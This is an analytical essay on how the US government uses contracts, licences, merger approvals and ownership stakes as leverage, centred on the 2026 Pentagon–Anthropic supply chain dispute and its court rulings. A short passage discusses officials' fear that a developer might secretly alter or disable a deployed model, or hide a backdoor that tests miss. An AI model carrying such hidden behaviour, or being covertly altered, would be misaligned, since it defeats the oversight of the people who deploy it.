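Some contract conditions cover more than what the government is buying. Since 2020 a federal statute has generally barred agencies from hiring a company that relies on equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the government's work. The Constitution, however, limits conditions on speech. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule governed what they said outside the programme. By the same reasoning the government may decline to buy a chatbot it considers biased, but probably cannot require the seller to change the one it offers the public.

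### When losing the sale would hurt

The table compares each purchase with the company's yearly revenue around the time of the deal. The percentages are approximate, and those for the cloud and AI contracts are calculated as if the government spends the full amount evenly over the term.

| Purchase | Yearly value | Company revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA programme with AT&T, 2011 | $189 million | $127 billion | 0.15% |
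| Hemisphere, AT&T, 2010 | $1.45 million | $124 billion | 0.001% |
| RSA's reported NSA deal | $10 million (one payment) | $310 million | 3% |
| CIA cloud, Amazon, 2013 | $150 million | $74 billion | 0.2% |
| Pentagon award, Google, 2025 | $100 million | $350 billion | 0.03% |
| Pentagon award, OpenAI, 2025 | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| Pentagon award, Anthropic, 2025 | $100 million | $4 billion | 2.5% |
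| Pentagon award, xAI, 2025 | $100 million | $0.5 billion | 20% |

Most of these companies could easily have given up the money. Its share of their revenue understates the pressure where a small division makes the decision, as at RSA, or where one respected customer attracts others, as at Amazon. It also leaves out the government's other powers. AT&T needed federal approval for mergers and radio spectrum, so it had reason to want good relations with the government regardless of what the NSA paid.

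The share of revenue at stake also did not predict which AI company would refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026. xAI, which had by far the most to lose for its size, accepted them, as did Google, which had the least to lose. Anthropic refused and was blacklisted. Its award had been worth more relative to revenue than Google's or OpenAI's, but its sales had more than tripled since the award, so by then the contract was worth less than 1 percent of its yearly revenue.

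## Exclusion from contracts: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic could easily afford to lose its Pentagon contract, so threatening to cancel it gave officials little leverage. They instead threatened to cut the company off from the rest of the government and from the Pentagon's other suppliers. When Anthropic refused their terms, they tried to do so. Two courts have since reviewed the exclusion under different laws and reached opposite results.

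### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than its public terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that attack without a human decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records as undisputed that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

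The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after an 18-month review and included it in the July 2025 awards despite the two exceptions. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, and officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exceptions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

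Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

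Hegseth held that no vendor should have a veto over the military. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot plan with confidence if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of the product. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Amodei had offered to make easy, but a weaker reason for what the Pentagon did next.

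### The ultimatum

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe. He gave Anthropic until the afternoon of Friday, February 27, to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with any agency or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

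Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Officials can clearly use it to get priority for something a company already sells. It is much less clear whether they can use it to change the terms of sale, because the regulations allow a supplier to reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the act, so no court had to decide.

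His two threats are hard to reconcile. To use the act, he would have had to treat Claude as essential to national defence, whereas the supply chain label treats a product as a danger to it. A military can depend on a product and also fear losing it, but it would normally look for a second supplier before banning the first.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. In a social media post the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared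 that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day. Later in the week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts with defence companies.

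### The fear that Claude would stop working

Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company believed the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also wrote that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that nobody could inspect the model well enough to rule out hidden biases or backdoors.

Michael supported these fears with examples of Anthropic's conduct. Its terms restricted the military more than the law did. By his account, its leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that officials would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a red line. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to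 Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael also complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" during the talks.

Anthropic replied that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Before the ban, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation the executive had asked about.

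The government did not contest this technical account, and its own argument changed within a week. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. By March 24 he described only the risk that a future version might contain something harmful. That risk is real, because the military will want newer versions and tests can miss a flaw that a developer has deliberately hidden. But it applies equally to every AI model supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining difference was that officials did not trust Anthropic. The courts therefore had to decide whether that distrust was enough to justify the government's action, and whether it came from Anthropic's contract terms or from its public criticism.

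### Two statutes

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court. Congress passed the older one in 2010 because it feared that foreign spies or saboteurs could tamper with military technology. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
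| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Main safeguard | The Pentagon must tell Congress which milder measures it considered | The company gets notice and a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
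| Which court reviews it | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

The early court rulings differed. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the 2010 law, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

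### Lin's finding of retaliation

In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for protected speech. If the company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Lin found the motive in the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk rose when the company took the dispute to the press. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the same restrictions for two years without recording any concern about a supply chain risk, and Hegseth first raised that concern after the dispute became public.

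Government lawyers answered that Anthropic's refusal to change the contract would have led to the same result on its own. Lin rejected this, partly because they had said in a filing that they feared Anthropic would secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. If so, she reasoned, signing would not have removed the danger.

Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law, which she read as covering covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its notices to Congress did not discuss milder measures, and Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating with the company, although Pentagon rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all commercial ties. Lin set aside the order and the designation, but the Pentagon could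 still choose its suppliers.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They focused on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law, reading it to mean that anyone who shapes how a product works so that it denies the buyer some function can pose a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

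Anthropic's argument that it has no "kill switch" also failed under that reading. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the judges wrote that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", so they did not need the claim about shutting Claude off in mid-operation. They also said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, because that law's definition is narrower.

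The majority agreed that free speech protections cover Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In their view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term that officials considered essential. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, March 2026) had similarly argued that refusing a term on principle is not itself speech, even when a company explains its principles.

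The refusal plausibly explains removing Claude from Pentagon systems, since a buyer that cannot get the terms it wants will usually stop buying. It does not explain well why agencies that do no military work were covered by a ban, or why contractors were told to end unrelated business. Lin was also judging these wider measures, so the two decisions contradict each other less than they appear to. The majority's account is weakest on Michael's memo, the main support for the designation they upheld, because he gave the company's conduct in the press as one reason the risk had grown.

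The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice. They held that even if the Pentagon should have warned the company first, the error did no harm, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on March 19 and responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his decision. Lin had concluded that the 2010 law required prior warning, and thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology before the damage was done. Her argument is stronger on this point, because an official who has publicly announced a "final" decision is unlikely to reverse it.

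Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so it should mean something similarly deceptive. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced it would have to give in to Hegseth or "risk being designated a national security threat". Her reading better explains why Congress listed such hostile acts. The majority's best textual point is that the 2018 law covers "any person", whereas the 2010 law is limited to adversaries.

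### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before the same panel or all its active judges. The company argues that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Pentagon declined to comment.

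Outside lawyers have given Anthropic's petition for rehearing some encouragement. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. As of November 20 the court had not announced a decision on the petition. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

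### What the exclusion cost

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The July 2025 award could have paid at most about $100 million a year. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times that amount, so nearly all of the financial pressure came from the threat to business unrelated to the disputed contract.

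The estimate comes from a company that was suing, and it assumes that the widest measures stayed in force. They lasted less than five weeks, from February 27 until Lin's order took effect in early April. More than one hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But the government cited press reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave these reports little weight because her injunction was protecting the company. However, no court ever suspended the designation under the 2018 law, so Anthropic evidently could grow with that label in force.

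The rules for contractors changed several times. Under Hegseth's February post, a company that used Claude for a customer service chatbot could not remain a defence contractor, an example from Lin that AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* repeats. After the April rulings, contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts but could use it for other work, MeriTalk reported. Trade associations told Lin that their members had already had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and had no clear guidance on products they had built with Claude's help.

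Cautious contractors can apply the ban more broadly than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that stops entirely gives up lawful uses of Claude to avoid the expense of proving that none of its defence work involves Claude.

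### Rivals' terms and other agencies

OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Google followed in April. The Pentagon got the clause it wanted from nearly every large supplier except Anthropic, but the punishment of Anthropic cannot explain every agreement, because some suppliers had agreed before they could have known about it. Google's contract mentions the two subjects of Anthropic's exceptions, but in wording that lawyers consider non-binding. This suggests that the Pentagon could tolerate such language as long as the supplier could not enforce it.

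Civilian agencies obeyed the president quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform on the day of Trump's post. Other agencies, including the State Department, the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cut off Claude within days.

This changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei and senior White House officials held talks about it on April 17 that Anthropic described as "productive and constructive". Around then, according to news reports in the court record, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the NSA were deploying it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while the department's lawyers defended the company's exclusion.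 Relations worsened again in June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the export order.

Officials wanted Anthropic's best technology, which limited how long they could keep the ban in place. Punishing Anthropic did not get them the clause. The company kept both exceptions and was still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain after the September ruling.

### What the Pentagon can do to the next supplier

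Unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes the ruling, a defense secretary can exclude an American supplier that openly refuses a contract term the department considers essential, without showing that the company intends harm. If he declares the matter urgent, he can act first and hear objections later. Unlike an ordinary refusal to buy, the exclusion also covers the company's work as a subcontractor. Every AI developer that trains new versions of its models could fit the majority's definition, because training "manipulates" them.

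CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says it leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warns in its petition of punishment for companies that refuse Pentagon demands.

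The ruling does not revive Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, which the government has not defended. It also does not extend the Pentagon's exclusion to civilian agencies. The 2018 law gives the heads of other agencies a similar power, but each would have to make a separate determination. Retaliation for speech is still unconstitutional, but Anthropic proved it before Lin largely because Trump and Hegseth had insulted the company in public and Michael had complained about the press in writing. An official who wanted to punish a critic could now cite a refused contract term and not mention the press, which would make retaliation harder to prove.

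## Licences, merger approvals and ownership stakes

To punish Anthropic, the Pentagon had to stop using Claude. An agency that withholds a permission gives up much less and can do more harm, because a company without the right licence may be unable to sell a product to anyone.

Bargaining over permissions usually follows the same pattern. Congress gives an agency a broad test to apply, such as whether a merger serves the public interest or whether an export endangers national security. This leaves the agency wide discretion, often with no firm deadline. Officials let the company know which concessions would help, and the company agrees if waiting would hurt it more, even when the concessions have little to do with the test. Suing rarely helps, because a company can appeal a refusal but a judge usually has nothing to review until the agency decides.

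American property law bars the worst of these bargains. In 1987 the Supreme Court heard the case of a couple whom a California agency would allow to rebuild their beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Court held that a condition on a building permit needs an "essential nexus" with the harm that the permit system exists to prevent. In 1994 it added that the condition must be roughly proportional to the harm. Courts have not generally applied these cases to export licences or mergers, but comparing a condition with the harm that the licence or merger review exists to prevent still shows how far officials have stretched their authority.

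### Foreign-owned networks

Global Crossing, whose fibre-optic network linked 27 countries, went bankrupt in January 2002. Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong and ST Telemedia, which the Singaporean government controlled, agreed to buy control of it. Hutchison withdrew in April 2003 during a national security review, and ST Telemedia went ahead alone. It needed the FCC to approve the transfer of Global Crossing's licences. In September 2003 the company signed a network security agreement with the FBI and the departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security, and the FCC made its approval conditional on the agreement.

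The *Washington Post* reported in 2013 that the terms required Global Crossing to keep a network operations centre in the United States that officials could visit with 30 minutes' warning. American citizens screened by the government were to handle surveillance requests quickly and in secret, and in many cases could not tell the company's executives and directors what they were doing.

The agreement did not authorize surveillance, and agencies still needed whatever legal process applied. It ensured that the company could respond quickly once they had it, and that the foreign owner would not learn whom the United States was watching. These terms match the risk of foreign ownership fairly closely. But according to the *Post*, the agencies' lawyers also got terms that went beyond the wiretapping laws, while the FCC delayed licences for months. The Global Crossing agreement became a model for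 later deals.

Team Telecom, the lawyers who negotiated these agreements, worked for years without a formal mandate or a deadline. China Mobile applied for an American licence in 2011, Team Telecom's agencies recommended refusal in 2018, and the FCC refused the licence in 2019. In April 2020 President Trump turned the group into a formal committee, chaired by the attorney general, with 120 days for a first review and another 90 for a second. The deadlines weakened the threat of delay, although the committee can pause them if a company does not answer its questions.

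### Encryption exports in the 1990s

In the 1990s the American government wanted to be able to read encrypted messages, and no law let it control what encryption people used within the United States. But it controlled exports, because it classed encryption as a munition. Most software companies preferred to sell one version worldwide, so export limits also affected what Americans could easily buy.

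Officials first tried to use government purchasing as leverage. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, split between two federal agencies, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. The scheme was voluntary, but the government persuaded AT&T to use the chip in a secure telephone and ordered thousands of the phones. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access to it. Few people outside the government bought the phones.

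The export limit had more effect. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export software with 40-bit keys, but usually could not export anything much stronger for general use. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker without a shortcut has to try them one at a time. In July 1998 EFF demonstrated a machine, built for less than $250,000, that tested about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long trying every key would take at that speed.

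| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1996 Lotus compromised on the export version of Notes by using 64-bit keys but giving the NSA 24 bits of each one, so the agency had to search only 40 bits while everyone else had to search all 64.

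In October 1996 the administration offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products for up to two years if they committed to building key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. The government would check their progress every six months, so a company that stopped cooperating could lose its permission to export.

The offer had failed by 2000. Foreign companies could sell strong encryption without key recovery, and customers had no reason to choose a product that let a third party read their messages. EFF's machine also made the reward less valuable, because an attacker with a modest budget could now break 56-bit encryption. The administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products in September 1998. In May 1999 an appeals panel found that the controls on publishing encryption source code violated the First Amendment, though the court later withdrew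 the ruling to rehear the case. Bills to relax the controls had wide support in Congress. In January 2000 the government let companies export most commercial encryption, of any key length, after a single technical review.

The terms of this bargain were public and applied to a whole industry, which probably hurt the government's position because software companies, civil-liberties groups and members of Congress could all attack the same policy. The weak encryption also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

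### A share of chip sales to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in exchange for export licences. President Trump said that he had asked Nvidia for 20 percent and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no rule requiring it.

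In December Trump announced a new version that covered Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip and raised the government's share to 25 percent. Two measures in January 2026 put this into effect. The Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began to consider applications case by case, on condition that a laboratory in the United States tested the chips first. The president then put a 25 percent tariff on the same chips when they entered the country. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, so the testing requirement sends those bound for China through the United States, where they incur the tariff. The companies cannot reclaim the duty when they send the chips on, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn.

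*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, describes the other terms. Sales of each chip to China may not exceed half its US sales, which CNAS estimated would allow up to 850,000 H200s. Exporters must certify that the shipments will not delay American orders and that prohibited users, such as military-linked companies, will not get access. CNAS thinks nobody can enforce most of this once the chips are in China.

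Nvidia accepted because a licensed sale is profitable even after the government takes a quarter of the revenue. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $30 to make, Nvidia earns $45 on a Chinese sale with a licence and nothing without one. The sale would stay profitable until the government's share reached 70 percent.

The tariff's legal basis is doubtful, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold* (2026) explains. The tariff law lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, but this tariff exempts most chips that stay in the United States, so it looks more like a charge for permission to export. The export control law forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration's defenders can answer that the charge falls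 on imports and that a company could avoid it by making the chips in America. No court has interpreted the fee ban, so the outcome of a legal challenge is hard to predict.

The companies most affected may not want to test the arrangement's legality in court. If Nvidia sued and won, the government could refuse the licences. The only suit the Congressional Research Service mentioned in March 2026 came from two Nvidia shareholders, who asked a Delaware court for access to company records and did not ask it to stop the arrangement. The government can keep a legally weak condition in place for a long time if the only party with a clear right to sue also profits from the deal.

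The testing and the checks on users address the danger that export controls exist to prevent, but paying the US Treasury a quarter of a chip's price does not make the chip less useful to the Chinese military. The payment also depends on China letting the chips in. In January, CNAS reported, Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s could not enter, and the authorities had told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary".

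### The US Steel golden share

A golden share is a small or symbolic shareholding that gives a government special rights, such as a veto. Chinese agencies hold comparable shares in some internet companies. In June 2025 the American government obtained a golden share as a condition of approving a merger.

The Japanese company Nippon Steel wanted to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion. President Biden blocked the purchase in January on national security grounds. Trump ordered a new review and then allowed the deal, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement and give the government a golden share. The share pays no dividends, but US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, cut its promised investment, or move production abroad. The share also restricts plant closures.

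The government soon used it when US Steel planned, in September 2025, to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telephoned the chief executive to say the administration would not allow this, and the company reversed its decision. Officials review the security of foreign takeovers to determine whether the buyer might endanger the country. Steelmaking capacity has some connection with defence, but keeping one unprofitable plant open has more to do with jobs. The conditions also continue after the approval, so the government can keep making demands long after it has given up the power to block the sale.

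### Intel

On August 7, 2025, Trump posted that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". Senator Tom Cotton had written to Intel's board about Tan's investments in Chinese companies. Tan went to the White House four days later. On August 22 Intel announced that the government would take 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share.

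Most of that money came from grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. Of these, $5.7 billion came under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking, and the rest from a programme for secure military chips. Intel had expected to receive the money without giving up ownership. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

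Trump connected the two events. "He walked in wanting to keep his job," he told reporters, and ended up giving the country $10 billion. Lutnick was already interested in turning grants into shares, so Intel might have faced the demand anyway. But if Trump's account is accurate, the threat put pressure on the chief executive personally, while Intel's shareholders bore the cost because the new shares diluted their holdings. The bargaining model doesn't account for this because it treats a company as one decision-maker.

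The investment has done well, with Intel's shares up nearly 400 percent by July 2026, although chip stocks had risen broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). But in *State Capitalism in America*, Sandler, a research fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that most of the administration's shareholdings lack a sound basis in federal spending law. MP Materials, a rare-earths company in which the Pentagon invested, warned investors that a court or Congress might find parts of its deal unauthorized.

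### Merger approvals at the FCC

No statute sets a firm deadline for the FCC to rule on a merger. Since 2025 the agency has approved several mergers shortly after the companies changed their internal policies.

Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), said in March 2025 that companies seeking approval should "get busy ending" diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that he considered discriminatory. On May 15 Verizon told the FCC that it was ending its DEI programmes, and the next day the FCC approved its $20 billion purchase of Frontier, a broadband company. T-Mobile made a similar announcement in July, and within days the FCC approved its purchase of most of UScellular. Verizon expected the Frontier merger to save it at least $500 million a year by the third year, so each month of delay put off about $40 million in savings. Ending a DEI programme costs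 a company very little money by comparison.

Later in July the FCC approved the $8 billion merger of the film company Skydance with Paramount, which owns the broadcaster CBS. Skydance promised to have no DEI programmes and to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS. Three weeks earlier Paramount had paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit in which Trump accused CBS of deceptively editing an interview. The FCC denied any link between the settlement and its review, and nobody has proved one. Skydance's promise to appoint an ombudsman is documented, however, and the First Amendment would probably have stopped the FCC from requiring one by rule.

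Carr argues that discrimination cannot serve the public interest. Earlier commissions under both parties also used mergers to get policies they had not made into rules. AT&T won approval to buy BellSouth in 2006 after promising to treat internet traffic neutrally for two years, and Comcast won approval to buy control of NBC in 2011 after promising cheap broadband for poor families. Those promises at least concerned the merged company's services. Hiring policies are further from the effects of a merger, and reviewing the news for bias brings the regulator close to editorial decisions. But the earlier cases make it harder to object to these newer conditions, because they established that the FCC may ask for almost anything in the name of the public interest.

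### Proposed stakes in AI companies

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give citizens a share of AI's growth. According to the American Action Forum, a conservative policy institute, reports suggested that the company could donate shares to start it. On June 5 Trump told reporters that he had discussed the idea of a public stake with AI executives. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* reported that this surprised some of the companies. Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* that, as Trump's advisers considered what to do with the shares, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

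Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of 50 percent of their equity to a public fund run by a seven-member commission. The fund would get voting rights and board seats. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and promised every American $1,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Those payments would cost about $340 billion a year, or nearly 5 percent of the fund's value, and most of that value would depend on share prices staying high.

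At the start of July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of the company, hoping that other developers would do the same. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary, and Google, Meta and Anthropic had not signalled that they would take part. Trump had spoken of discussing partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported on July 6 that no talks about a stake had taken place. Both accounts could be true if Trump meant something less specific than a shareholding.

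The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (August 28, 2026) noted that as of July the White House had released no details. The government could convert Intel's grants into shares because Congress had already approved the grants. AI developers have no comparable grants to convert, so a deal with them would probably need an act of Congress.

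OpenAI made its offer while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour. OpenAI had argued for public ownership before the government restricted any release, so the timing doesn't prove the investor was right. But nobody in government had to ask for a concession, because OpenAI, like any company waiting for a decision, could offer one itself. By July it also had a reason to, since the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic its export order in June.

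### Shareholder, customer and regulator

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that AI companies benefit from public research, energy infrastructure, government contracts and access to chips, so the public should receive part of the value it helped to create. He notes that the Indian government may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public computing power. Shares also have a practical advantage over an income tax, because a company that spends everything on growth can become very valuable while reporting losses and owing little tax.

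The main objection to ownership stakes is that a government cannot fairly regulate a company it partly owns. Senator Angus King asked Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, whether officials would pass a rule that reduced such a company's profits. Senator Tim Kaine raised the related concern that other bidders for contracts would expect the Pentagon to favour a company in which it held shares. In the same month, an AI developer could deal with the government as a shareholder, a customer and the authority deciding whether the developer may release a model.

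A larger stake gives the government a stronger financial motive to go easy on a company. If a safety review delayed a release and took $10 billion off OpenAI's value, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose $500 million, which is trivial beside annual federal spending of about $7 trillion. With the 50 percent stake in Sanders's bill, it would lose $5 billion and would also have directors on the board. At 5 percent, money is a weak motive for leniency. Political credit is a stronger one, because officials who have announced a successful investment will not want to spoil it. Sandler observes that the administration already measures success by share prices.

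The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, warns that officials with a stake in an AI company could press it over what its models may output, much as they pressed US Steel over its Illinois plant. Officials used veto rights to press US Steel, though, and an ordinary small shareholding would add little to the government's existing power over licences and contracts.

Kalash accepts most of these dangers and proposes safeguards. An independent fund would hold the shares, with limited or no voting rights. The company would get no protection from competition or safety law, no preference in procurement and no promise of rescue. These terms would help, but they would depend on the restraint of the sitting US president. The president appoints the heads of both the regulators and the Treasury, and a later president could rewrite the fund's rules unless Congress had fixed them in law.

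A general tax on AI companies would avoid the conflict, because the government would collect from all of them and have no reason to prefer one. It would also cover companies that do not exist yet. Senator Mike Rounds worries that the government could hold shares in one developer when a better one emerges.

A government stake could also lead to a rescue, because the leading developers are spending far more than they earn. Taxpayers cannot lose money on donated shares, so Fortune's (2026) description of a stake in such companies as "a bailout in a blazer" is too strong for OpenAI's proposal. Taxpayers could still lose money later if a government that had put those shares into children's accounts felt obliged to save the company.

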